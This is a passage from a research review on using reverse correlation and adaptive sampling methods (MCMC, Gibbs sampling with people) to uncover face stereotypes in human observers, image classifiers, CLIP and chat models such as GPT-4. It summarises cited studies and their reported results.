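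Racial bias can enter the results when a generator rarely makes some kinds of face, because observers cannot show a preference between kinds they hardly ever see. Given how well raters agreed, Peterson and colleagues should have been able to predict more accurately how Black a face would look to them. They suspect that their generator made too few Black faces. In *Capturing variability in children's faces*, researchers sorted through 50,000 StyleGAN2 faces by hand to collect 80 to 100 children in each of five racial categories, partly to counter the generator's tendency to produce White faces. Stable Diffusion, a newer generator, may have another form of the same problem. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2025) found that it depicts people of the same race as looking much alike.

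The same problem would affect an audit that uses one generator to examine another model. If a vision-language model associates managers with being older, and most of the older faces in the generator's pool are men, its classification image will look male even if gender has no effect on its choices. The auditor might then report the generator's stereotype as the model's.

Auditors could estimate the leak by running a program that picks faces by age alone and checking which other features appear in the resulting image. They could also measure age, gender and other features in every face and use regression to separate their effects, as long as the pool contains enough unusual combinations, such as older women. Repeating the test with a different generator would help, but two generators trained on similar portraits may share correlations. Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues (2020), in *Gibbs Sampling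 with People*, recommend confirming results in controlled experiments that do not depend on the generator.

Another solution is to build faces from parts that the researcher can vary independently. *In the face of diversity* (Gosetti, 2025) used a three-dimensional face model with adjustable shape and complexion to study how White Western and East Asian observers judge trustworthiness and dominance. The two groups gave similar ratings to faces of each ethnicity but relied on partly different features. Of the features specific to one group, only those used by Western observers resembled smiles and frowns. Reverse correlation thus revealed a difference that did not appear in the ratings, as it would need to do in an audit of an AI model. However, varying every feature independently also produces combinations that are rare in real faces.

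### Letting earlier answers choose the next face

Most faces in a random pool are poor examples of any particular category, so participants spend many trials on uninformative pictures. Adaptive sampling shifts the trials towards better examples of the category. Sanborn and Griffiths's *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People* adapts a standard computer method for sampling from a probability distribution that is too complex to calculate directly. The participant's choices replace one step of the computation.

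The procedure starts with any picture, x. The computer makes a random change to it to produce a proposal, x*, and the participant picks the one that belongs to the category c. The chosen picture becomes the new x, and the process repeats. If p(x|c) is the probability that the participant assigns to a picture within the category, the theory assumes that they accept the proposal with probability

p(x*|c) / (p(x*|c) + p(x|c))

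After enough trials, the chain of chosen pictures becomes a set of samples from p(x|c). To see why, suppose there are only two faces, and the participant considers face A three times as probable as face B and therefore picks A on 75% of trials. If the chain spends three-quarters of its time at A, it moves from A to B on ¾ × ¼ of all trials and from B to A on ¼ × ¾. These are equal, so the proportions stay at three to one. The same is true for every pair of pictures, as long as the computer is as likely to propose x* from x as x from x*.

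Many people choose the better picture more consistently than this rule predicts. Sanborn and Griffiths allow for this by raising each probability to a power γ, and the chain converges to a distribution proportional to p(x|c)^γ. The most probable pictures stay the same, but the spread changes; for a bell curve, γ = 4 halves the standard deviation. A narrow set of samples can therefore mean either that the category is narrow or that the participant is consistent.

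Sanborn and Griffiths tested the method on categories whose true shape they knew. They taught participants that the heights of farmed fish followed a particular bell curve, then ran three chains per person. They excluded eight people whose chains never crossed, a sign that the chains had not settled. For the 40 people analyzed, the average height in the samples matched the training well, but the spread tended to be too large.

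### Why a chain returns a distribution

A chain collects examples of farm fish that also show how much farm fish vary, whereas a classification image from the same task would estimate what separates them from other fish. This matters most when a category has opposite subtypes. Older and younger scientists, for example, cancel out in a classification image, but a chain can visit both. If the random changes are small, the chain may get stuck at one subtype, so researchers start several chains from different places.

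Chains can also give clearer averages. In *Capturing human category representations by sampling in deep feature spaces* (2018), researchers ran both methods in the latent space of a generator trained on Asian faces. The average "happy" face from the chains had a full smile, while the classification image barely showed teeth. Thirty people consistently preferred the chain averages as pictures of each category. The comparison somewhat favours chains, because the strength of a classification image depends on how the researcher scales it.

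But a chain doesn't always show what is typical. Sanborn and Griffiths assume that both pictures are about equally probable outside the category. If participants instead compare the category with people in general, whose faces have probability g(x), then under their formula the chain converges to a distribution proportional to p(x|c)/g(x). The samples in the earlier librarian example then wouldn't show that most librarians are white. Asking participants to choose the more typical librarian might reduce this problem.

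The generator also affects what chains produce. If White faces fill 80% of the latent space's volume, a chain will produce about 80% White faces even when the participant has no preference about skin colour.

Chains are usually too slow to run with a single participant. *Quickly recovering comprehensive individual mental representations of facial affect* describes a faster version that uses a neural network as a "gatekeeper" for the proposals. In an experiment with 90 people, chains for facial expressions converged in about ten minutes. *PriorProbe* (2026) uses an emotion-recognition network to propose only faces that are likely to belong to the category. If the network proposes a face with probability G(x), regardless of the current face, the balance argument gives a distribution proportional to p(x|c) × G(x). Researchers can correct for G(x) except where it is close to zero. In an audit,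 a gatekeeper would therefore mix a second model's classifications into the results.

### Replacing the choice with a slider

A choice between two pictures provides at most one bit of information. Harrison and colleagues replaced this choice with a slider that changes one of the numbers that describe the picture. The participant moves the slider until the picture best fits a word. On the next trial, the slider changes the next number, and after the last number the cycle starts again.

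If ℓ is how well a picture fits the word, the theory gives the probability of choosing slider position i as

e^(γℓᵢ) / the sum of e^(γℓⱼ) over all positions j

As in the pairwise method, γ measures consistency. The samples converge to a distribution proportional to e^(γℓ). When ℓ is the logarithm of p(x|c), the distribution is proportional to p(x|c)^γ, the same as for the pairwise chain. But ℓ can also measure a quality that doesn't correspond to a category, such as pleasantness.

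In a test with eight colour words, such as "lavender", raters judged that colours from the sliders fitted the words better than colours from pairwise chains. The advantage remained after the researchers accounted for slider trials taking longer.

For faces, Harrison and colleagues reduced StyleGAN's latent space to the ten dimensions that varied most. They ran three chains for each of six words, including "intelligent", "trustworthy" and "youthful", with 293 participants in the United States. Several people contributed to each chain, so the samples represent the group rather than any individual. Another 179 people rated the faces, and the ratings improved rapidly during the first ten steps, one for each dimension, then changed little. Trustworthiness was hard to capture, as it had been for Albohn and colleagues.

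At each step, the researchers averaged five participants' slider positions. This reduces noise but also narrows the distribution. If the answers follow a bell curve, averaging five of them cuts the standard deviation by more than half. The published faces therefore vary less than people's individual ideas do. If people had favoured two opposite positions, the average would have fallen between them, but the researchers found little sign of such splits.

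They also traced StyleGAN's biases through the experiment by having people describe its training photographs, its random faces and the final samples. Women in the training photographs looked younger than men on average, and the generator exaggerated the difference. Men more often wore glasses and formal clothes, which raters associated with intelligence. The chains for "intelligent" could therefore drift towards men even if participants had no gender stereotype. In one version with American participants, all three chains ended with a White man. In another with a more international group, the three final faces included a woman and a man who was not White. With only three chains per group, this difference could easily be due to chance.

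These samplers rely on some inconsistency in the observer's answers. If an observer always picks the better picture, the chain moves to the nearest peak and stays there, so the result is again a single picture. This matters for language models such as GPT-4, on which researchers have since run the same samplers, because a model's settings can remove all randomness from its answers.

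## Neural networks and language models as observers

Vision researchers ran reverse correlation on neural networks several years before anyone used adaptive samplers on GPT-4. They used classifiers as observers, which are networks that sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. A classifier assigns a class to any picture, even pure noise. Researchers also know how well it performs on real pictures, so they can check whether a template explains its ordinary behaviour.

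### White noise and image classifiers

Borji and Lin trained a small network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, until it classified 99.2% of test digits correctly. They then gave it a million squares of white noise and averaged the squares it assigned to each digit. Most of the averages for 0 to 7 were easy to recognise. The network labelled most of the noise as 8, perhaps because an 8 shares a lot of structure with other digits.

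Borji and Lin measured how much information the averages contained by using them as a simple classifier. They scored each test image against each average, as a linear observer would, and chose the class with the highest score. This classified 25.8% of the digits correctly, compared with 10% by chance. They also tried CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. The averages from a million noise patterns did not resemble the classes, but they still classified 23.71% of the test photographs correctly, where chance is again 10%.

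Alignment probably explains the difference in appearance. Handwritten digits in MNIST are centred and similar in size, so the same pixels matter for most examples of a digit. A frog in a CIFAR-10 photograph can face left or right, fill the picture or sit in a corner, so a pixel that counts towards "frog" in one photograph may count against it in another, and those effects cancel in an average. Even averages of the real training photographs classified only 28.69% of images correctly, compared with 63.1% for averages of real digits, so no simple template of this kind does well on CIFAR-10. Faces over a fixed base image are more like digits, because the eyes and mouth stay in the same place.

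A template can be informative without being recognisable. Borji and Lin tested logistic regression, a classifier that adds up weighted pixels. When they averaged the noise squares it assigned to each digit, the averages did not look like digits, but they classified 47.6% of test digits correctly, nearly twice as many as the network's recognisable averages. The classifier's actual weights classified 83.8% correctly. Part of this gap arises because each noise square goes to whichever digit scores highest, so the average for one digit also reflects the weights of the other nine.

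White noise becomes very inefficient when there are many classes. Borji and Lin gave a million noise patterns to networks trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Templates from the best network classified 0.18% of images correctly, compared with 0.1% by chance, and 564 classes received no noise pattern. The noise images were much smaller than the pictures the networks had learned from, which may have made the results worse.

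Noise that resembles real images can help. Borji and Lin built random patterns from the components that best described the training images, and accuracy rose to 35.5% for digits but fell slightly, to 21.67%, for CIFAR-10. When the noise came from a generator trained briefly on digits, about 100 images were enough to produce templates. But those images already contained faint digit shapes, so some of what appears in the templates comes from the stimuli.

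Another way to find which parts of a picture an observer uses is to hide all but a few randomly placed windows, known as bubbles, and record which windows lead to correct answers. Murray and Gold (2004) proved in *Troubles with bubbles* that, for linear observers with internal noise, this method recovers much less information than reverse correlation. Researchers have since adapted both techniques to classifiers of written digits, sounds and sleep recordings, with interpretable results.

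Reverse correlation can show what a medical classifier relies on. *Sleep deprivation detected by voice analysis* gave each voice classifier between 9,800 and 20,000 random inputs. The study averaged the inputs that a classifier labelled as recorded after sleep deprivation and subtracted the average of those it labelled as recorded before. To reduce the number of inputs needed, the study varied a compressed description of the sound instead of every frequency separately.

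### A face task for networks and people

In *Implementation-Independent Representation for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Humans in Processing Faces*, Song, Qu and colleagues (2021) gave networks and people the same reverse correlation task on a social category, gender. Each image showed a face midway between the average man's and the average woman's, overlaid with the noise that social psychologists usually use, which is defined by 4,092 numbers. Sixteen students each classified 1,000 noisy faces, and each network classified 20,000.

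Song and colleagues retrained the last layer of two neural networks to tell men from women. VGG-Face had originally learned to recognise 2,662 individuals, and AlexNet to sort pictures into 1,000 kinds of object. After retraining, VGG-Face classified 98.6% of new faces correctly and AlexNet 89.3%.

The classification image from VGG-Face correlated with the human one at 0.73, while AlexNet's correlated at −0.04. A third network, with the same architecture as VGG-Face but trained on objects, also produced an image largely unlike the human one. The difference therefore seems to come from what the networks had learned before the gender task, not from their architecture. An auditor could not assume that two models with similar accuracy, or even the same architecture, have the same template.

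VGG-Face's results matched people's mainly on coarse features. The correlation was 0.87 for the coarsest noise patterns and 0.11 for the finest. Some of that drop may be estimation error, because the finest patterns account for 3,072 of the 4,092 numbers that must each be estimated.

Song and colleagues then tested the templates on 26,902 real faces without noise, scoring each face by how well it matched each template. Women's and men's scores differed by 1.62 standard deviations with the VGG-Face template and 1.58 with the human one. A scrambled template gave a difference of 0.30. AlexNet's template gave −0.35, which means it ranked the faces in the wrong direction.

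AlexNet classified 89.3% of real photographs correctly as men or women, so it must use some information that distinguishes them, but its template did not capture that information. Song and colleagues conclude that AlexNet relies on different features from those people use, but it may also respond to noisy faces differently from clean ones. In either case, a template made from noise may not explain what a model does with ordinary pictures, so researchers need to test the template on such pictures.

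*Transplantation of Taste for Facial Attractiveness of Individuals* (Naito, 2019), a conference abstract, comes closer to a test with a known answer. Naito trained networks on individual people's ratings of attractiveness, then used reverse correlation on both the people and the networks. Each network's template correlated significantly with the template of the person whose ratings it was trained on. People partly share standards of attractiveness, so a stronger test would also check whether each network matched its own person better than it matched other people.

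### The colours of six objects according to GPT-4

Language models can answer a much wider range of questions than classifiers, including questions about categories that no one trained them to label. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, asked GPT-4 about the colours of chocolate, lemons, strawberries, grass, eggshells and lavender. GPT-4 saw no pictures. Each colour was a code of three numbers for hue, saturation and lightness. The researchers compared four methods:

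- In direct prompting, they asked GPT-4 for the code that matched an object.
- In direct sampling, they drew a code at random, asked whether it matched the object, and kept it if GPT-4 answered yes.
- In Markov chain sampling, GPT-4 repeatedly chose between the current code and a changed version of it. Nine times in ten the change was small, and otherwise the new code could be any colour.
- In Gibbs sampling, GPT-4 received two of the three numbers and filled in the third, as people do with a slider.

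Each method ran for 500 steps. The researchers ran four separate chains for every method except direct prompting, which gave 2,000 samples per object. They checked convergence with a standard statistic that compares variation between chains with variation within them, and accepted values up to 1.1. Gibbs sampling typically reached this level within ten steps. Markov chain sampling was slower, as it is with people. Chains that converge from different starting points can still agree on the wrong distribution.

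Zhu and colleagues compared the results with the colours that people chose in Harrison and colleagues' slider experiment. They divided the colour space into 1,800 bins and calculated the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. They also measured the distance between the most probable colours. The last two rows of the table are averages over the six objects.

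| | Direct prompting | Direct sampling | Markov chain | Gibbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Lemon | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Strawberry | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Grass | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Eggshell | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Lavender | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Average Hellinger distance | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Average distance between peaks | 7.2 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 6.6 |

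Markov chain sampling came closest to the human distribution for four of the six objects. Zhu and colleagues conclude that adaptive methods significantly outperform static ones, but the averages only partly support this. Gibbs sampling is adaptive, yet it did only slightly better than the static methods on the Hellinger distance. On the distance between peaks, Gibbs sampling did worse than direct sampling, which almost matched the Markov chain.

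Even the best distances are close to the maximum. The overlap, measured as 1 minus the squared Hellinger distance, is at most 0.34 for lavender and 0.04 for grass with the Markov chain. Some of this distance comes from having too few samples for so many bins. Two sets of 500 independent draws from the same uniform distribution over all 1,800 bins would be about 0.87 apart, compared with about 0.23 if the colours filled only 100 bins. The colours of a lemon should fill a small part of the space, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a distance of 0.95, although successive steps in a chain are similar and so carry less information than independent draws.

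Differences in spread are also hard to interpret, because averaging five people's answers at each step narrowed the human distribution, and a chain's spread depends partly on how consistently the observer chooses.

"Recovering" is therefore too strong a word for these results. GPT-4's colours did not closely match people's. More importantly, similarity to people cannot show whether the method recovered GPT-4's own associations, which may differ from human ones. Researchers could test this by using the samples to predict GPT-4's choices between new pairs of colours, or by checking whether different methods give the same answer. Here the methods gave quite different distances from the same human data.

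### Chains that converge to a false answer

Zhu and Griffiths used a related procedure in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) to study GPT-4's prior beliefs, meaning what it expects before seeing specific evidence. They ran 100 chains of questions, using GPT-4's answer to each question to determine the evidence in the next. If the model combines evidence with its prior beliefs according to the rules of probability and draws its answers at random from the resulting distribution, the answers eventually become samples from the prior.

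Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, show what happens when a model does not draw its answers this way. In one task, the model receives the number of heads in ten coin flips and predicts the number in 100 flips. The computer then simulates ten new flips, using the predicted proportion as the probability of heads, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the model just scales up the results it is given, so that three heads in ten flips becomes 30 in 100. The next simulated set of ten may have two heads or four, and the number drifts until it reaches zero or ten. It then stays there, because the model predicts that every future flip will be the same. Over many chains, the procedure creates the appearance of a belief that coins always land on one side, though the model has no such belief. Of the chains that start from three heads, 30% end at all heads, compared with 60% of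 those that start from six.

Cui and Yu therefore recommend varying the starting value. If the final distribution depends on it, the chain is not sampling a prior. GPT-4o mini failed this test on the coin task, even though the researchers had set it to answer with some randomness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B passed, and their distributions did not pile up at the extremes. All the models passed when the task was to predict how long a person would live. Because a model can pass on one question and fail on another, researchers have to repeat the check for each category.

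A model that always picks the better option can end at the same point from every starting value, so passing this test does not prove that the spread of the samples is meaningful.

Other work has extended sampling to richer material. *Characterizing Similarities and Divergences in Conversational Tones in Humans and LLMs* (2024) compares people with language models using chains that alternate between naming the tone of a sentence and writing a sentence in that tone. *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (2026) describes how to sample several variables together by having a language model fill in one at a time, given the others. With variables such as a person's job, age and gender, this method could estimate which combinations are likely under the model, without any pictures.

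### Direct attempts on social categories

Searches of preprint servers, PubMed and the web in early December 2026 found no study that used a vision-language model, a language model or an image generator as the observer in a standard reverse correlation task on a social category. Conference abstracts in vision science are harder to search, so the searches may have missed a small experiment.

The closest attempt uses adaptive sampling instead of averaged noise. In *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL 235B. The models chose which of two generated faces better fitted a word such as "criminal", "trustworthy" or "intelligent". The image generator FLUX produced the faces, using ten sliders that each changed one aspect of the face. A program trained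 and labelled 64 candidate sliders, from which the researchers selected ten that were recognisable and useful.

Cherep and colleagues changed one slider at random on each trial and had the model choose between the old face and the new one. Letting the models move the sliders themselves was impractical because the models went back and forth or took tiny steps. For each model and word, the researchers ran ten chains of 2,000 trials and took the median position of each slider, where 0.5 means no preference.

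Averaged over the four models, eyeglasses unsurprisingly had the highest slider value for "intelligent", "hardworking" and "serious", and smiling had the highest for "fun" and "trustworthy". But all four models also chose faces with less of the feature labelled "East Asian" for "attractive", "trustworthy", "intelligent" and "hardworking", though three of them chose more of it for "youthful". The slider labelled "Masculine/Receding Hairline" was below 0.5 for the same four positive words in every model, and above 0.5 for "criminal" in three of them.

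The strength of these preferences varied. For "criminal", the masculine slider averaged 0.65 across models and reached 0.87 for Gemini. If the log-odds of choosing a face rise steadily along the slider, a median of 0.65 means the model prefers the masculine end to the other by odds of about 3.6 to 1. A median of 0.87 means odds of about 200 to 1.

These results suggest that current models make stereotyped choices between faces, but do not isolate the cause. A slider that combines masculinity with a receding hairline also changes apparent age. The "East Asian" slider might alter skin texture or expression as well as ancestry. Cherep and colleagues chose sliders that point in independent directions in an embedding space, but the visible features may still vary together. The four models also judged faces from the same generator and sliders, so a flaw in the images could bias all their choices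 in the same direction, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. The researchers describe the associations as properties of the generator, sliders and model together.

The results show associations in the models' choices, but they do not show that ordinary tests would miss them. Cherep and colleagues compared their method with two simpler ones, in which models rated individual faces or chose between faces while nine of the ten sliders stayed fixed. Both produced weaker preferences. However, the rating method uses scores from 1 to 10 directly as weights, which makes preferences look weaker. If a model's rating rises steadily from 4 to 8 along a slider, the weighted median is only 0.58. The researchers also did not count what the models produce when someone asks for a picture or story about a criminal, so the study does not show whether output-level tests would detect the same associations.

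Another approach includes the image generator itself. In *Saying the Unsaid*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had AI systems draw two objects side by side, describe the drawing, and draw a new picture from the description, repeating this for five rounds. They counted how often both objects were still present. With OpenAI's GPT-4o and DALL·E 3, 246 of 400 pairs lost at least one object. Whether a pair survived was almost unrelated to how similar the two words or pictures were, but the results correlated at about 0.5 between systems from three companies.

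Researchers could start such a game with a male nursery teacher and record how often he turns into a woman. However, either the describing model or the drawing model could introduce the change, so the game would not show which one had the association. Some details are also lost for reasons unrelated to the pairing of gender and job. When Zhao and colleagues started with a single object, it disappeared or changed in 26.4% of games.

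### Does unfamiliar noise produce meaningless choices?

Models learn mostly from clear photographs and illustrations, which look unlike a grey face covered in random patches. A vision-language model might therefore choose between noisy faces based on incidental textures that don't affect its judgements of real people. AlexNet's misleading gender template shows that this is a realistic worry.

In *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026) provide more evidence by testing models on objects that happen to look like faces, such as electrical outlets. They asked the models whether each was a human, animal, cartoon or alien face, or something else. They also showed them background from the same photographs, the face-like area with its tiles shuffled, and a patch of its average colour. The table gives the percentage of "human" answers for 400 objects that people had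 not seen as human.

| Model | Face-like area | Background | Shuffled | Single colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59% | 12% | 25% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 51% | 52% | 59% | 100% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 19% | 28% | 86% | 31% |

LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL gave similar answers for the face-like areas, but only LLaVA-1.5 was responding to the arrangement of the features. Qwen2-VL called every plain patch human, and when Chen and colleagues asked it to describe 20 of them, it described a person each time. But LLaVA-1.5 called all the shuffled and single-colour images human when the question mentioned that the picture might contain a face-like pattern. These are small, older models, and the newest ones may do better, but the controls would be just as useful for them.

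A two-image forced choice avoids part of this problem. If a model tends to answer "human" to anything, that tendency applies equally to both noisy faces and doesn't affect which one it chooses. Mirrored noise patterns also have the same texture and strength, so a general bias toward grainy pictures has no effect.

A model's preference for contrast can still affect the template. One pattern in a pair may happen to darken the eyes and mouth of the base face, while its inverse lightens them. A model that always picks the face with stronger contrast would then produce a template that looks like the base face. Researchers can check for this by correlating the template with the base image.

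The strongest reply to the objection is to test the template on pictures without noise, as Song and colleagues did. If a model's "manager" template predicts which of two ordinary portraits it picks as the manager, the association is not confined to noisy pictures. Using realistic generated faces would avoid the noise but would introduce the generator's own correlations between features.

Unfamiliar pictures are also a problem when a diffusion model is the observer and its prediction error is the score. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (Fukiage, 2026) measured this error in 25 image and video generators. For single images, the error mainly reflected the content and complexity of the scene. Removing a shadow could lower the error even when the scene became less realistic.

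Comparing closely matched pairs worked much better. Fukiage flipped the eyes and mouth in photographs of faces, which looks grotesque when the face is upright but is hard to notice when the whole face is upside down. The models' prediction errors showed the same pattern. For the best generator, the increase in error correlated at 0.84 with how much less natural people found the altered face.

This supports comparing two versions of one face, as reverse correlation does, instead of relying on a generator's score for a single picture. But Fukiage gave the generators a neutral prompt or none, and measured naturalness, not fit to a category. It remains to be tested whether the difference in error between captions such as "a manager" and "a person" is as informative, and whether it works with heavy noise.

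### Do choices reflect concepts or assistant training?

A chat model's choices may reflect how its developers trained it to answer more than what it associates with a group. It may refuse to pick the more criminal-looking face, or favour a minority group because it has learned that this is the safer answer. A classification image would then show how the model was trained to answer rather than the underlying association.

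In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) give the same concern as a reason to use indirect methods. For example, GPT-4 advised against stereotyping when asked directly whether women are poor managers, but in a word task it often linked the name Julia with "home" and Ben with "management".

How well this reply works depends on the question. Asking which face looks more like a manager may seem harmless, whereas asking which looks more like a criminal openly calls for a negative judgement. The four models that Cherep and colleagues tested still made the choices, and most preferred the more masculine face for "criminal". So assistant training had not removed every stereotyped preference, and it might have created some. The researchers note that their method cannot tell whether a preference came from the original training data, later training or the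 test itself.

The instructions can also change whose view the model gives. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) prompts the model to "approximate how people in society might intuitively judge others", even if those judgements reflect stereotypes. This makes a refusal less likely, but a model could answer correctly just because it has learned the stereotype. Zhu and colleagues told GPT-4 that it was a participant in a colour task, which may also have made it more likely to imitate a person. Researchers could run the same pairs with and without such instructions, and if the template stays the same, it is less likely to come from playing a role.

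If a developer has released versions of a model from before and after assistant training, researchers can also compare the two. The earlier version may not follow instructions well, but researchers can read the probabilities it assigns to the two answers. Assistant training did not create a template that appears in both versions, but it is the likely source of one that appears only in the later version.

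A company that screens job applicants with a chat model uses the trained version, and applicants face the model's choices whether those choices come from old photographs or from later instruction. The source matters more to someone who wants to fix the problem, or who claims that the choices show what an image generator would draw.

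## Controlled experiments on how models judge faces and descriptions

Researchers can test why a model prefers a face by changing one feature and keeping the rest the same. In these designed experiments, they choose the features in advance, whereas reverse correlation varies features at random. Designed experiments provide most current evidence about which social judgments models make and which features drive them.

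### Which features affect CLIP's judgments

CLIP, an openly available vision-language model, scores how well a picture matches a phrase. Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, tested it on 18,000 synthetic faces. Their creators had started with 100 generated faces and made six versions of each (Asian, Black and White women and men), otherwise as alike as possible. They then varied each version's age, smile, lighting and head position in steps.

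Hausladen and colleagues scored how closely each face matched phrases such as "a photo of a friendly person", using adjectives from psychological theories of how people judge others. They then subtracted the face's score for the same phrase without the adjective. This correction mattered because even the plain phrases matched faces of Asian women more closely, and faces of Black men less closely, than those of the other groups.

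When two pictures differed in only one attribute, changing the smile altered the scores more than changing the age, and changing the lighting altered them about as much as changing the age. This ranking depends partly on how far each attribute varied, because the attributes have no common scale. A broader smile generally raised the scores for positive words and lowered those for negative ones. Lighting moved both in the same direction, which the researchers interpret as a change in how easily CLIP can process a face.

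Smiling had an unusually strong effect for Black women. Their least smiling faces had the lowest competence scores of any group, and their most smiling faces had the highest. Their warmth scores also changed distinctively with age, falling from youth to middle age and then rising, while those for White women rose and then fell.

An ordinary classification image could miss both patterns. One based on a White man's face would not show how strongly smiling affects judgments of Black women. If the base were instead a middle-aged Black woman's face, the gains in warmth from making her look older or younger would largely cancel out, like the two types of scientist in the earlier example.

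The age patterns for Black women did not appear in two collections of real photographs. Hausladen and colleagues think that uncontrolled differences in expression, lighting and pose hid them. Alternatively, the face generator may have depicted ageing differently for Black women. This is less likely because human annotators found the changes equally effective in all groups, but the groups' faces did differ slightly in brightness. The study used only one version of CLIP. It also varied age with a single expression, so it cannot show whether a smile matters more for older women.

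### Impressions that many people share

In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) tested 43 CLIP models on the 1,004 generated faces for which Peterson and colleagues had collected human ratings. For each of 34 attributes, they subtracted a face's score for one description, such as "shy", from its score for the opposite, "outgoing", and correlated the differences with the average human ratings.

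The models matched people's impressions more closely when people agreed more with each other. Across three families of models, the correlation between human agreement and the models' match with people was 0.72 to 0.76. Noise accounts for part of this, because ratings are harder to match when people disagree about them. But each average came from at least 30 people. Even if two people's ratings correlated at only 0.1, a model that predicted the true average perfectly could still correlate with the measured average at about 0.88, and most of the models' results were far lower.

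The amount of training data also mattered, while the size of the model made no detectable difference. The table gives the average correlation with human ratings for models trained on three datasets.

| Attribute | 80 million pictures | 407 million | 2.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Attractive | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Smart | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
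| Trustworthy | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| White | −0.03 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

Models' trustworthiness scores resembled people's ratings only when the models were trained on the largest dataset. Wolfe and colleagues did not vary the features of these faces independently, so the models may have matched people's ratings by relying on different features than people did. In one large model, trustworthiness scores correlated with scores for happiness and smartness, whereas people's ratings of trustworthiness correlated with their ratings of cuteness.

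CLIP can classify faces by race, so the near-zero correlation for "White" probably means that the phrases failed to bring out what the model had learned, possibly because captions seldom mention that a person is White. A low score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an association.

The link with human agreement also matters for finding hidden stereotypes, because models learn widely shared impressions best, and testers probably already know about those.

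Wolfe and colleagues also tested three versions of Stable Diffusion, which use the text-processing part of CLIP to interpret prompts. They generated 25 portraits for each end of each attribute, then used a program fitted to the human ratings to tell the two sets apart. For Stable Diffusion XL-Turbo, the program's F1 score, which is 1 for perfect classification, was 0.98 on "attractive" but 0.12 on "trustworthy". Labelling every portrait "trustworthy" would score 0.67. A generator can therefore share a component with models whose judgments of trustworthiness somewhat resemble people's, yet produce faces that don't fit those judgments.

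### Reading character from faces

Chat models also make such judgments when researchers ask for them directly. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* (Lehr, Lothe and Banaji, 2026) reports 13 experiments on four models, with nearly 8,000 trials. The experiments used computer-generated faces that earlier researchers had altered in steps to look more competent or more trustworthy to people. On each trial, a model had to choose between two versions of a face that were two, four or six standard deviations apart.

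All four models judged competence and recommended whom to hire as a university president, whose startup to fund and who should manage a retirement portfolio. The table shows the percentage of trials in which they chose the more competent-looking face.

| Model | Competence, 2 SD apart | Competence, 6 SD apart | Decisions, 2 SD apart | Decisions, 6 SD apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.0% | 98.0% | 48.3% | 89.4% |
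| GPT-5 | 84.0% | 100% | 91.1% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 87.0% | 100% | 76.7% | 88.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.5% | 92.5% | 69.5% | 100% |

Newer models were no less biased than older ones. When recommending whom to hire or fund, GPT-5 followed even small differences in appearance, whereas GPT-4o chose at about chance level when the differences were small.

In other experiments, GPT-4o chose the expected face as more trustworthy on 73% of trials. When asked which face was more likely to belong to a serial killer, human trafficker or fraudster, it picked the less trustworthy-looking one on 69% of trials. Lehr and colleagues had first removed the crimes that GPT-4o would not answer questions about, so these results do not measure how often it refuses such requests.

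Models might rely less on faces in real hiring, where they would also have information about each candidate's experience. In these experiments, they saw only faces and were instructed to follow their instincts when unsure.

GPT-4o may also exaggerate human bias. From earlier ratings, Lehr and colleagues estimated that people would choose the more competent-looking face about 63% of the time, compared with 88% for GPT-4o. But the gap might partly reflect differences among people, since all of GPT-4o's answers come from a single model, and one person who answered hundreds of times might also be more consistent than a group. The researchers leave open whether GPT-4o is more biased than people or just more consistent.

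The evidence that the bias extends to other species is weak. On 66% of 150 trials, GPT-4o judged monkeys that people had rated as nice more trustworthy than monkeys rated as mean. The reported test treats these trials as independent, but they involved only ten monkeys, five of each kind. A model that ranked the ten by something unrelated to niceness would do at least this well about a quarter of the time. More trials with the same pictures would not fix this, just as more raters cannot make up for having only one classification image per group.

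The human faces were better controlled because each pair showed the same face before and after a measured change, but that change altered many features at once. Faces that people consider competent also tend to look more masculine, so a model could choose masculine faces more often without ever generating a claim that men are more competent. Lehr and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4o associated men with male-dominated jobs but did not rate male candidates more highly for them. Researchers would need to vary the other features while keeping masculinity constant to find out whether masculinity drove the choices.

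Photographs of real people avoid some of the problems with generated faces. *Beauty and the Bias* (Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues, 2025) compared photographs of 462 people with beauty-filtered versions of the same photographs. Seven openly available models answered questions such as whether the person was confident or insecure. On average, the filter significantly changed a model's answers in 86.2% of 91 scenarios, though this figure doesn't measure how large the changes were. Filters may also smooth skin and make people look younger, so attractiveness may not be the only cause.

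### Stories about a typical day

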